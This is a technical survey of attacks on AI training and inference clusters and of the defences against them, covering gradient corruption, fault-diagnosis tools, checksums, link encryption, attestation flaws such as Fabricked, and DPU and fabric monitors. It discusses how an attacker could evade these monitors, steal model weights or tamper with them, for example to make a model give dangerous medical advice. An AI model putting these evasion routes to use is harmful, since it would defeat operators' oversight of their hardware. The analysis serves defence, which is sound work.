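In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits during training on a single GPU to find out which errors matter. Only flips in a number's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, had a measurable effect on the model's final loss. Errors were also far more harmful in the backward pass, where the GPU calculates gradients, than in the forward pass. An attacker can choose to flip the damaging bits, which random faults usually miss.

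Altenbernd and colleagues also found that one bad value can waste an entire training step. When the gradient's overall size exceeds a limit, training software commonly multiplies the gradient by limit ÷ size. If one value makes the size infinite, that factor is zero and every gradient becomes zero. They expect this to discard the work of thousands of GPUs in distributed training, although they did not test it there. An attacker who could change one number on a link might therefore disrupt a job for as long as the access lasted, and the operator might see only a numerical fault.

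### How well fault-diagnosis systems work

Large operators have automated much of the search for faulty machines. ByteDance's system, described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), checks driver errors, PCIe bandwidth, memory repairs and GPU temperature every few seconds. It also investigates when a job has had no RDMA traffic for 10 minutes. When the evidence clearly points to one machine, the system stops the job and removes that machine without further diagnosis.

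ByteDance's engineers argue that removing a suspect machine quickly is often better than finding the exact cause, because idle GPUs are expensive. This makes sense for reliability and may also stop an attack. But an operator who wants to know whether there was an attack has to save the machine's logs and memory before repairing or restarting it.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that locates faults using timing records from collective operations. If a job hangs, the tool maps which GPUs are waiting for which others. If a job is slow, it adds up the time each GPU spent in collectives. The GPU with the lowest total is usually the one causing the slowdown, because it joins last and waits the least. In a test with about 1,500 injected failures, the tool identified the exact server in about 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates.

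That is an excellent result for faults, but an attacker could cause a false diagnosis by delaying the data going to a healthy GPU. That GPU would join the next collective late, and the tool would identify its server as faulty. The operator might then replace the server while the attack continues elsewhere.

Failures can also spread between groups of GPUs, so the first alarm may come from a machine far from the cause. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), an existing monitoring system for collectives handled these cascading failures poorly. The paper's Fault Analyzer tracks whether each operation has started, which helps find the first one that failed. In one case, it helped engineers find the faulty server that was causing repeated restarts of a job on 8,000 GPUs.

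*Guard* (2026) combines monitoring during training with separate tests of each server, and catches some slow servers that standard tests miss. It reports that efficiency per training step improved by up to 70% and that variation between runs fell from 20% to 1%. These figures measure the benefit to training, not the detection rate. *ARGUS* (2026) traces performance on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. It follows earlier systems such as Minder, C4 and Mycroft, which look for faulty machines or trace problems in collective operations.

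No one appears to have published a test of these systems against a deliberate attacker. The systems mostly react when a job fails, hangs, slows down or reports a hardware error. A passive tap, or a covert channel that uses 0.04% of a link's capacity, would probably trigger none of them.

### How many alarms would be real

The earlier example of Blackwell racks assumed one real alarm in a year, but a longer attack would raise more. The same monitor checks every link once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs with 18 NVLink links each, it would raise about 259 false alarms a day.

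If an attacker uses one link for an hour and the monitor detects the attack in 99% of those minutes, it raises about 59 real alarms, and 19% of that day's alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate is one in 100,000, there are about 2,592 false alarms and only 2% of the alarms are real.

Grouping alarms by link should help, because all 59 real ones come from the same link. The operator could wait to respond until a link raises alarms in two consecutive minutes. If false alarms were independent, they would trigger a response about once in ten years across the whole cluster.

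But real faults are not independent. A loose connector can cause an alarm every minute until someone fixes it. If ten links a day develop a fault that lasts an hour and looks like an attack, the operator has eleven incidents to investigate on the day of the attack, and only one is the attack. Ten is plausible because Borrill cites an Alibaba figure of 0.057% of links between adapters and switches failing each month, and at that rate about three of the cluster's 180,000 links would fail outright every day. The two-minute rule would also miss an attack that lasts only seconds.

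Google faced a similar problem while training the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It repeated about 0.25% of steps because it suspected silent corruption, and 6% of those repeats involved real hardware corruption. A million steps would include about 2,500 repeats and 150 real cases. Google could accept so many false alarms because software repeated each suspect step immediately and compared checksums from each device to find the faulty one. On earlier runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours.

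After a link monitor raises an alarm, the software could check for tampering by repeating the all-reduce over a different route and comparing the totals. This would not detect data theft.

### Checking the sum

A checksum over the whole collective operation could detect changes that link CRCs miss. Before the all-reduce, each GPU computes a check value, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in its gradient. All GPUs use the same weights. After the all-reduce, each GPU computes the same weighted sum on the total it received. The result should equal the sum of all the GPUs' check values.

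The weights have to be random and secret. If they were all 1, an attacker could add 5 to one number and subtract 5 from another without changing the check value. The GPUs also have to exchange their check values over a route that the attacker cannot alter. For the 10 GB gradient in the earlier example, a GPU that reads memory at 5 TB/s would need about 4 milliseconds to read both its gradient and the total, plus some time for the arithmetic.

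Rounding makes the check less precise. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit training format, rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%, so the two sides will rarely match exactly. The operator has to allow a margin, and an attacker can hide small changes within it. Integer arithmetic would avoid this problem but require changes to the training software. There appears to be no public test of such a check against an attacker on a real AI cluster.

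Comparing hashes at both ends of a transfer would help locate a change. If the sender's and receiver's hashes differ but the link reports no CRC errors, the data probably changed inside a device. That device could have defective memory or malicious firmware, so the operator would still have to inspect it.

### Repeating the calculation

Ma and colleagues found that checksums on individual matrix multiplications did not reliably detect corruption on the faulty servers. They suggest adding a spare copy of the model that repeats one other copy's work at each step and compares the gradients. With 128 regular copies, the spare would add less than 1% to the hardware. With random selection, it would take 128 steps on average to reach a particular faulty copy.

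Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a step only when something looks wrong. Their detector measures the typical size of the changes to the model's parameters and compares it with the previous step. It raises an alarm if

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

where ΔR is the difference between the two steps, μ is the average difference during the warm-up phase, ΔG is the increase in the gradient's overall size, and α sets the sensitivity. They chose α = 0.05. If ΔG is 4, the alarm goes off when the difference is more than ten times its usual value.

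Repeating suspicious steps removed almost all of the damage from injected faults in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest model's final loss was 3.50 without faults, 3.61 with faults, and 3.50 with faults when the software repeated suspicious steps. The detector added about 1% to training time and gave no false alarms in the fault-free runs. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects the most vulnerable calculations more directly, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to running time. Its tests also used injected faults.

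Whether a gradient check can detect tampering on a link depends on when it runs. If each GPU checks its own gradient before the all-reduce, the operator can locate a defective GPU but misses any later change on a link. A check after the all-reduce covers the links, but it raises the same alarm on every GPU, so the operator cannot use it to identify the source.

Repeating a step also works better against random faults than against attackers. A random fault rarely produces the same wrong result twice, but an attacker can make the same change each time, so the two results match and the software accepts them. To guard against this, the operator would have to repeat the step on different GPUs and over different links. An attacker could also avoid the repeat by making changes too small to trigger the detector.

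### On-chip monitors

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes building attack detection into the accelerator itself, to detect bit flips in a model's stored weights while the model is answering requests. Counters would measure properties of each neural network layer's outputs, such as how many values are close to zero and how widely the values vary. A small classifier on the chip would then compare these measurements with a profile of the healthy model.

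Rahaman and colleagues report detection rates of up to 98% for image models and 74% to 95% for language models. With a single random bit flip in an image model, the detector was right 91.3% of the time and had a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. With eight flips, its accuracy rose to 97.4% and its false-alarm rate fell to 2.9%. In tests limited to image models, the detector also caught at least 93.8% of attacks by attackers who knew what the counters measured and chose flips to avoid detection.

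It was much weaker against small changes. For bit flips in the mantissa, the part of a number that holds its digits, detection accuracy was 70% to 75% and the false-alarm rate was 10% to 15%. Automatic repair worked well for most image models but poorly for language models. After 100 bit flips cut a small Llama model's accuracy from 67.3% to 22%, repair raised it only to 27%.

The hardware does not exist yet, so Rahaman and colleagues measured detection with software that imitated the counters and fed a large classifier. They estimated the chip's overhead separately, using a design with a much smaller classifier: under 3% more energy, under 4% more chip area and about 10% more time per answer, or about 6% with only 20 counters. It is unclear how much accuracy the smaller classifier would lose. The design also depends on trusted firmware, and they have yet to study how harmless changes in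 the requests a model receives affect it.

*BARE-AI* does not monitor links. If someone altered an intermediate result on its way between two GPUs, the next layer's outputs might change enough to show in the counters, but Rahaman and colleagues did not test this. The method also does not cover theft or gradients during training.

As with *GPUGuard*, the false-alarm rate is too high for people to investigate every alarm. If 10,000 chips each made one decision a minute, a 2.9% rate would produce more than 400,000 false alarms a day. The monitor could at most trigger an automatic second check, such as hashing the weights.

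## What encryption and attestation add, and what they hide

Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading a link, and the authentication that comes with it lets the receiver detect changed data. Hermes, the PCIe attack mentioned at the start, is the clearest argument for encrypting the link between a CPU and a GPU. *Hermes Attack* (2020), presented at USENIX Security in 2021, calls it the first attack to steal a whole model.

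The captured PCIe packets carry the model's weights as copies into GPU memory, mixed with commands whose format the researchers had to reverse-engineer. They then picked out the relevant packets, corrected their order and decoded each one. On three NVIDIA GPU platforms, the stolen models were as accurate as the originals.

### How a receiver notices a changed packet

Most link encryption uses AES-GCM, which encrypts each packet and produces an authentication tag, a short check value that depends on a secret key. The two ends agree on the key when they set up the link, and they number the packets. The sender uses the key and the packet's number to generate a string of random-looking bits, combines it with the data, and sends the result with the tag.

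For a packet with two 16-byte blocks of encrypted data, the tag is

tag = C₁·H³ + C₂·H² + L·H + M

where C₁ and C₂ are the encrypted blocks, L records their length, H is a secret number derived from the key, and M is a mask derived from the key and the packet number. The receiver calculates the tag again and rejects the packet if the two values differ.

The arithmetic resembles a CRC's, but an attacker can correct a CRC without knowing any secret. Here, an attacker who adds d to C₁ must also add d·H³ to the tag, which they can't calculate without H. PCIe tags have 96 bits, so a random guess has about a 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ chance of being right.

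The packet number protects against replay, in which an attacker records a valid packet and resends it later. By then, the receiver expects a different number and therefore a different mask, so the old tag no longer matches. Ethernet sometimes loses packets, so its encryption methods write the number into each packet, and the receiver rejects any packet whose number is too old or has already been accepted.

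Rejected packets leave a record. On PCIe, a failed tag is an uncorrectable error, which the device can report through Advanced Error Reporting. The receiver also treats the encrypted stream as insecure until both ends set it up again. On Ethernet, the devices count packets with failed tags separately from packets rejected because of their packet numbers.

A failed tag is much stronger evidence of tampering than a CRC error. PCIe checks CRCs and resends damaged packets before it checks the tag, so ordinary noise almost never causes a failure, which leaves defective hardware, a software bug or an attack. No operator appears to have published how often tags fail in a production cluster, so the share of real attacks among these alarms is unknown. Rejected packet numbers are weaker evidence, because packets routinely arrive out of order under multi-path protocols such as MRC.

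### PCIe encryption and its weaknesses

The PCIe 6.0 standard includes an encryption method called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which manufacturers can also add to PCIe 5.0 devices. A related standard, TDISP, governs how a device joins a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the cloud operator's software cannot read it. Together, IDE and TDISP could let a GPU or network adapter access that memory directly over an encrypted link.

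NVIDIA's GPUs do not yet work this way. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still has the CPU encrypt the data and place it in an unprotected buffer, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. On an H100, the CPU and GPU derive 44 separate keys for this, divided by purpose and direction. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption.

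IDE itself has had problems. In December 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) described three weaknesses, which four Intel employees had found, according to The Hacker News (2025):

- CVE-2025-9612: PCIe allows some kinds of packets to overtake others, and the standard lacked a check on the receiving port. An attacker could reorder packets so that the receiver used out-of-date data.
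- CVE-2025-9613: Each reply carries the number of the request it answers. If a request timed out and the device did not clear it completely, the receiver could accept the wrong data as the answer to a later request with the same number.
- CVE-2025-9614: If a device did not completely clear an encrypted stream or change its keys, the receiver could accept packets left over from earlier use.

These weaknesses let an attacker misuse genuine packets without breaking the encryption, so the tag check can pass and the alarm described above may never go off. The CERT Coordination Center warns that operating systems and applications may not detect the problem either.

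AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the severity of the reordering flaw at only 1.8 out of 10, largely because the attacker needs local or physical access and high privileges. That score is reasonable for most servers, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on IDE for its intended purpose of stopping people with access to the bus.

The flaws affect certain Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005 processors, according to SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors*. The CERT notice lists NVIDIA as unaffected but gives no reason. It lists the status of 19 of its 25 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as unknown. The body that maintains the PCIe standard has issued a correction, which reaches users through firmware and hardware updates.

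### Which links an operator can encrypt

NVLink had no encryption on Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode lets several Hopper GPUs serve one confidential virtual machine, but it encrypts only the traffic between CPU and GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* attributes the lack of encryption between GPUs to performance. An attacker with access to the switches or cables could therefore read what the GPUs exchange.

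Blackwell added NVLink encryption as part of a confidential computing mode that the operator has to turn on and combine with a confidential virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested this encryption on a server with eight B200 GPUs. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that the same kind of protection would cover all the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections in a Vera Rubin rack. There appears to be no independent test of that claim yet.

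UALink's first specification, published in 2025, also includes encryption and authentication. It is unclear how much of this the first products, including AMD's Helios rack, will support.

Ethernet has had encryption, called MACsec, for much longer. MACsec protects a single hop, so each switch decrypts the packet and encrypts it again before passing it on. Its original 32-bit packet numbers are too short for an AI cluster. An 800 Gb/s link carrying packets with 4,096 bytes of data would use them all in about three minutes and then need a new key. The later 64-bit numbers would last more than 20,000 years at that rate. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to a packet, or less than 1% at this size.

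IPsec encrypts traffic from one server's adapter to the other's, so the switches in between never have the key. Recent NVIDIA adapters can do this in hardware. With a different key for every pair, 10,000 adapters would need about 50 million keys. Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard intended to replace RoCE, avoids this by letting the adapters in a group derive their keys from a shared secret. With any shared secret, however, one compromised member can expose the whole group's traffic.

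| Link | Protection | Status in October 2026 | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe to NVIDIA GPUs | Encryption by the CPU and GPU | Shipping since Hopper | No |
| PCIe in general | IDE and TDISP | Some processors support IDE; software support is still arriving | No |
| NVLink on Hopper | None | Not available | No |
| NVLink on Blackwell | Encryption in confidential computing mode | Shipping; independently benchmarked | No |
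| NVLink on Rubin | Encryption across the rack | Announced; no independent test found | Unclear |
| UALink | Encryption and authentication | Specified; product support unclear | Unclear |
| Ethernet, one hop | MACsec | Widely available | No |
| Ethernet, adapter to adapter | IPsec | Available in recent adapters | No |
| Ultra Ethernet | Built-in transport security | Specified in 2025; products are new | Optional |

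### What encryption costs

NVIDIA advertises nearly the same throughput on Blackwell with confidential computing as without it. Asad and Grunseid tested this by running each workload with protection on and off on the same machine. Their results broadly agree with NVIDIA's claim for well-configured inference, but they found much larger slowdowns for training and for some common software. They work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they are independent of NVIDIA but have some stake in the results.

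| Work on B200 GPUs | Loss of throughput, or extra time for training |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Answering requests, one GPU, modified software | Usually under 1% |
| Answering requests, four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Answering requests, eight GPUs | 2.8–3.6% |
| Answering requests, eight GPUs, short answers | 14.4% |
| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% |
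| Training, eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The encryption itself accounts for little of the loss on a single GPU. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted control channel. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling commands. The 34–39% loss occurred because the GPU had to wait for each new word fragment to be copied back to the CPU. Moving that copy to a background task removed nearly all of the delay.

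With several GPUs, NVLink encryption becomes the main source of overhead. It reduced the bandwidth of direct copies by 11% to 18%. For collective operations, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10%, but their bandwidth figures imply 16% for an all-reduce (from 185 to 156 GB/s) and 13% for an exchange in which every GPU sends different data to every other. Small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long, 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

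Training exchanges more data than inference, so it slows down more. An operator would have to decide whether protection is worth having a training job take about nine weeks instead of eight. It may well be for a company that worries about theft by its cloud provider, but a company that trains on its own guarded machines has less to gain.

Confidential computing may slow training most when the work spans several servers, a case Asad and Grunseid did not measure. With it on, their network adapters could not read GPU memory directly, so data had to pass through host memory at both ends. The encrypted path from GPU to CPU ran at about 10 GB/s. In the earlier example with two racks, the 0.14 GB that each GPU sent to the other rack would take 14 milliseconds on this path, compared with about 3 milliseconds through a 400 Gb/s adapter. TDISP should eventually let data bypass host memory if both the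 GPU and the adapter support it.

### What an attacker can still observe or do

Encryption hides the content of packets but not their timing or number, and barely changes their size. Someone copying a 1 TB model still has to move about 1 TB. NVIDIA restricts some precise timers in confidential computing mode to make timing attacks harder. But Asad and Grunseid could still read the GPU's global timer, so an attacker might be able to use it. No one appears to have repeated the NVLink timing attacks with encryption on.

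*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found further leaks between the CPU and an H100. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's management processor but leaves the headers and queue positions readable. A malicious host might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing those positions. Large transfers through this processor also took longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA but did not build a working attack that steals data.

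They also read the GPU's entire 16 MB control area from the host, four bytes at a time, to see what remained exposed. With protection on, 99.78% of the readings were zero, but 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values. NVIDIA does not document what most of these fields mean, so it is hard to judge whether they matter. The researchers could not fully check the path that carries weights and user data because the software that controls it is closed-source.

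A compromised endpoint is a more serious problem. GPUs must decrypt data before computing with it, and an attacker who controls a program at either end can use the link's keys. A model stolen this way crosses the network as properly encrypted traffic with correct tags. The same applies to a compromised DPU if the operator uses it to encrypt the server's traffic.

Encryption does not prevent disruption and may make it easier. If an attacker changes one bit of an encrypted PCIe packet, the authentication check fails and the whole stream has to restart. Without encryption, the same change might silently alter a gradient. For most training jobs, a reported interruption is far better than an undetected wrong result. NVIDIA's confidential computing does not guarantee availability, and an attacker who controls the host can switch the machine off.

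### What a monitor can no longer read

An operator who encrypts a link also prevents its own monitoring equipment from inspecting the content. How much visibility the operator loses depends on where the encryption ends. With MACsec, each switch handles the unencrypted packet, so packet sampling and port mirroring still work there, but an attacker who takes over the switch can read everything. With IPsec, a compromised switch reveals much less, but the operator's samples normally show only the adapters' addresses and the packet size, not the queue pair or whether the packet is a read or a write.

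On NVLink, the operator loses less, because there was never a practical way to record the traffic's content. The switches should still be able to count bytes on each port, but Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's detailed GPU tracing turns off in confidential computing mode, so performance tools can no longer follow individual operations on the GPU. The switches also can no longer copy one packet to several GPUs. NVIDIA's in-switch gradient sums use the same feature, so they are probably unavailable too.

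Confidential virtual machines also keep the operator's security software out, since their purpose is to hide a tenant's work from the operator. Only the tenant can watch for suspicious programs inside the machine, while the operator can still see how much traffic it sends and where. They would therefore have to share their records to investigate an attack.

For most operators, encryption is still the better choice on links that an outsider could tap. Reading the content of traffic helps only if a monitor can recognise stolen weights or altered gradients among terabytes of similar numbers, and no such monitor appears to exist. Traffic volumes, addresses and failed authentication tags are more useful in practice, and most of them remain available when traffic is encrypted.

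### How attestation works

Encryption is of little use if the device at the other end is an impostor or runs altered firmware. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement that a device makes about its identity, firmware and configuration. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* traces the process on an H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create a signing key. A measurement here is a hash of the code.
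3. A verifier in the customer's virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates, from the GPU's up to NVIDIA's own, and asks NVIDIA whether it has withdrawn any of them.
4. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurements.
5. The verifier compares these with the values that NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware and rejects the GPU if any of them differ.

Attestation can reveal an attack that leaves no trace on the link. For example, if someone installs altered firmware to falsify the NVLink counters, the GPU's measurements should no longer match NVIDIA's reference values. But the check covers only the moment when the GPU makes its report, and an attacker who later exploits a bug in approved firmware may leave every measurement unchanged. Customers also have to trust NVIDIA, which issues the certificates, approves the firmware and publishes the reference values.

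Attestation relies on secure boot, in which a chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it. On NVIDIA's GPUs, a small security processor starts first and verifies the code for the next processor. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks the first processor's firmware.

Retimers and switches need the same protection because they also run firmware and carry all the traffic. A retimer works on the electrical signal below the encryption layer, so malicious firmware in one could delay or damage encrypted packets but not read them. Malicious firmware is more dangerous in a switch that handles unencrypted data, as NVSwitches do in Hopper systems. NVIDIA's verification software for Protected PCIe therefore checks the switches as well as the GPUs.

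A GPU's report does not cover every chip along the route. A customer can verify a retimer only if the retimer can produce its own signed report and the operator shares it. Otherwise, the customer has to trust that the operator bought genuine parts and kept their firmware up to date.

### Fabricked

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, showed that a platform can pass attestation even when its protection does not work. Their attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, misconfigures Infinity Fabric. AMD uses that name for both the links between its accelerators and the network that joins the parts of a CPU. The attack targets the CPU network, and the researchers did not test it on accelerator links.

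A security processor inside the CPU prepares a table that records who may access each page of memory. The processor's writes to this table travel over Infinity Fabric, and the server's boot firmware sets some of the routing rules. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to remain secure even if an attacker controls it. Fabricked gets around this in four steps:

1. Altered boot firmware leaves out two calls to the security processor, one of which would lock the routing rules.
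2. Just before SEV-SNP starts, the attacker's software changes a rule so that writes to the table's addresses go to a device that does not exist.
3. The security processor writes the table and reports success, but the writes never reach memory. The table keeps the contents that the attacker put there earlier.
4. The attacker restores the normal route. Because the false table allows it, the attacker can now change memory that SEV-SNP should protect.

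Two faults made this possible. The security processor did not check that the boot firmware had locked the rules. The fabric also applied its rules for devices before its rules for ordinary memory when a request came from the security processor, but not when it came from the main CPU cores.

To forge an attestation, the researchers started a legitimate virtual machine and saved the encrypted record of its measurement. They then started an altered virtual machine and copied the saved record into its protected data. The security processor signed the false measurement with its genuine key, so the customer's check passed. The attack worked every time on the Zen 5 server processor they tested.

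Another version of the attack turned on a debugging mode after the victim had completed attestation, which let the host read and write all of the victim's memory. The debugging setting was encrypted, so the attacker replaced its encrypted block with different values until the right bit changed. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The victim could not detect the failed attempts or the change.

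For an AI customer, this could also undo the encryption between CPU and GPU. The virtual machine holds the keys for that link, so a host that can read its memory could take them. Schlüter and colleagues did not test this with a GPU, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says more generally that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and the attack became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD acknowledged the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) and took responsibility for coordinating the fix. Schlüter and colleagues propose that the security processor check or set the lock itself and then rebuild its map of memory. They also recommend correcting the order of the routing rules, which might require new hardware. Their paper does not describe AMD's final patch, so it is unclear from the paper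 whether AMD fixed one fault or both.

The researchers had no suitable board for testing the older Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors, and they could not examine Intel's equivalent because its checks are proprietary. The lack of a similar result for Intel is therefore weak evidence that its design is safe.

Customers can partly protect themselves by checking the firmware version in AMD's attestation report and refusing servers that lack the fix. An operator worried about an outside attacker can buy boards that start only with firmware signed by the board's manufacturer, which would block the first step. But SEV-SNP does not check for that feature, so a customer who distrusts the operator cannot rely on it.

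## Monitors placed outside the host

An attacker who takes over a server can switch off its security agents and edit its logs. Operators therefore also run monitors on computers that the host does not control: the DPU, the BMC and the machines that manage the fabric. An intruder on the host has to break into a second computer to disable one of these monitors. But most of the monitors record little or nothing about the links between accelerators, and researchers have found ways to attack several of them directly.

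### What a DPU reads from its host

NVIDIA's main threat monitor for BlueField DPUs is Argus, part of its DOCA software. Argus uses DMA to read the host's memory, with no software on the host, and doesn't inspect packets. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it takes information only from the kernel's data structures, which list running processes, open files and TCP connections.

To find these structures, Argus identifies the host's Linux version and loads a map of where that version keeps them. It scans the memory at an interval the operator sets, and a policy engine discards irrelevant activity. The rest becomes either an event, such as the start of a process, or an alert. For containers, Argus also checks whether each running program and library matches the original container image.

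If an intruder starts a copying tool inside a training container whose image does not include it, Argus raises a high-severity "Foreign Binary Executed" alert. Argus can supply details such as the program's name, location, hash and command-line arguments, which give much better attribution than a link counter does.

NVIDIA's full list of Argus alerts has no entry for RDMA or NVLink. The network alerts cover only TCP, such as warnings that a connection has carried more data than a set limit or stayed open too long. Argus might record the short TCP connection that two programs use to exchange RDMA keys, but if they then move a terabyte by RDMA, that data isn't included in the connection's byte count.

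Argus could miss a program that starts and finishes between two scans. An attacker who controls the kernel can also try to leave misleading data in the structures that Argus reads. Argus has an alert for hidden processes, so it evidently checks for some of these tricks, but NVIDIA does not publish how many it catches.

According to NVIDIA's guide, Argus supports only x86 processors, and Arm support is planned. In an article on BlueField-4, NVIDIA says that Argus supports both. The difference matters because the Vera CPUs in NVIDIA's current racks are Arm processors.

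The same article claims that DOCA detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "software-only agentless approaches". It does not name those approaches or give a detection time in seconds. It also advertises 800 Gb/s, but that figure is for other parts of DOCA, which enforce rules on network and file access. There appears to be no independent test of either claim, and NVIDIA gives no detection or false-alarm rate for Argus.

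A DPU can filter only the traffic that passes through it, and most gradient traffic probably does not. In NVIDIA's rack designs, the BlueField DPU normally handles storage and outside connections, while separate ConnectX adapters carry the traffic between GPUs. The adapters serving a single Rubin GPU can send 1.6 terabits per second, twice the DPU's advertised filtering speed.

### How UFM Cyber-AI looks for anomalies

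Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) is NVIDIA's management software for InfiniBand, and its Cyber-AI version adds anomaly detection. NVIDIA sells a dedicated server for this version with its own InfiniBand adapters and secure boot, so a compromised host in the cluster does not control the monitor.

The input consists of counters from switches, ports, adapters and cables, together with a map of the fabric and its tenants. NVIDIA's *Cyber-AI Analytics* describes how the software calculates the change in each counter over five minutes and then adds up the changes by hour. It uses the results in several ways:

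- For the whole network, it compares each hour with the previous month and raises an alert if a measurement differs by more than 20%.
- For each link, it calculates how far the readings are from their usual values and assigns a severity.
- For each partition key, which usually corresponds to a tenant, it reports congestion above 70%.
- It predicts link failures 1 to 24 hours ahead, using a model trained on the readings that preceded earlier failures.

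The operator can change the 20% threshold. A sample alert in NVIDIA's *Suspicious Behavior* has a severity of "Critical" and a probability of 85, and lists the counters that contributed to it. The dashboard then shows graphs of those counters and a recommended action.

This could reveal a sustained flood or a large change in a tenant's behaviour, but it is poorly suited to detecting theft. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 Rubin GPUs uses 10% of its network capacity on average. It would send about 720,000 TB an hour, so the hourly volume would have to rise by about 144,000 TB to cross the 20% threshold. Copying a 1 TB model would have no visible effect. Even in a five-minute reading from a single GPU's connection, which can send about 60 TB in that time, the copy would add only about 1.7% of capacity. The cluster-wide alarm could also go off whenever a large training job starts or ends.

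When a server belongs to two partitions, the tenant alerts also cannot show which one caused the congestion. The software calculates the alerts by matching port counters with a list of each port's partitions, and the server's counters combine the traffic of both.

The cable analysis may be more useful against physical attacks. For each optical channel, the software learns the normal combination of voltage, temperature, laser current, and transmitted and received light, and it raises an alert when a reading is unlikely for that channel. This might reveal a splitter that diverts some of the light, and NVIDIA lists "intrusion" among the things the analysis covers. However, the analysis runs once a day, and NVIDIA does not state how small a drop in light it can detect.

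NVIDIA also gives no accuracy figures for the failure predictions. Reliable predictions could help an operator interpret an alarm, because a link that goes down without signs of wear deserves more attention than one the software had already marked as likely to fail.

### Neither monitor covers NVLink

Neither Argus nor UFM Cyber-AI appears to record NVLink traffic. In an undated article, NVIDIA said it planned to add GPU and DPU counters to Cyber-AI, but its manual for a current UFM appliance still describes Cyber-AI as a tool for InfiniBand scale-out networks.

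NVLink has separate management software called NMX. As NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation* explains, one part collects data, another analyses it and a third configures the network. The analysis part can run machine-learning models to find patterns, but NVIDIA says its purpose is to predict the system's health. An operator could build an attack detector on the metrics and logs that NVIDIA's *Collected Data* describes, but the detector would have the same limits as the NVLink counters.

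The BMC is also outside the host, but it mainly records temperature and power draw, along with GPU errors on some servers. A power reading could show that a supposedly idle GPU was busy, but it would be little help in finding a covert channel on a GPU that was already training a model.

The table follows a training job from the start of the program to its outside connections.

| Part of the job | BlueField with DOCA | UFM Cyber-AI | Other monitor outside the host |
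|---|---|---|---|
| Program starts on the server | Process, hash and arguments | Nothing | BMC: power draw |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Nothing | Nothing | NMX: port counters |
| GPU to network adapter over PCIe | Nothing listed | Nothing | BMC: GPU errors on some servers |
| Server to server over InfiniBand | Only traffic that passes through the DPU | Port counters, congestion, cable readings | None needed for counters |
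| Server to server over Ethernet | Only traffic that passes through the DPU | Nothing | Switch counters and packet samples |
| TCP connection to storage or the internet | Process, data volume and duration | Port totals, if it crosses InfiniBand | Network firewall and switches |

External monitors are therefore best at detecting an intruder on the server and large changes on the scale-out network. For NVLink, they provide a safer place to store the counters but no new kind of measurement.

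### Attacks on DPUs and BMCs

A monitor that can read all of a server's memory is also an attractive target. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk at the 2026 CanSecWest security conference, Lyakhov and Michael showed how to bypass secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. They used the bypass to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious software that loads before the operating system. They then used DMA to attack the host from the DPU.

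BlueField-3 is still in use as a security monitor. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), a deployment guide from July, instructs operators to run Argus on it. An attacker with a bootkit on that DPU could probably suppress Argus's alerts or send false ones. Later that month, NVIDIA released security updates for BlueField and ConnectX products, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). It is unclear whether these updates fixed the secure-boot bypass.

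The bootkit research came from Eclypsium, a hardware security company. In October 2026, the company showed that such an attack could change a model's answers, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In one test, the researchers remotely altered the model's weights and greatly increased its estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a user with chest pain got advice from a model to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

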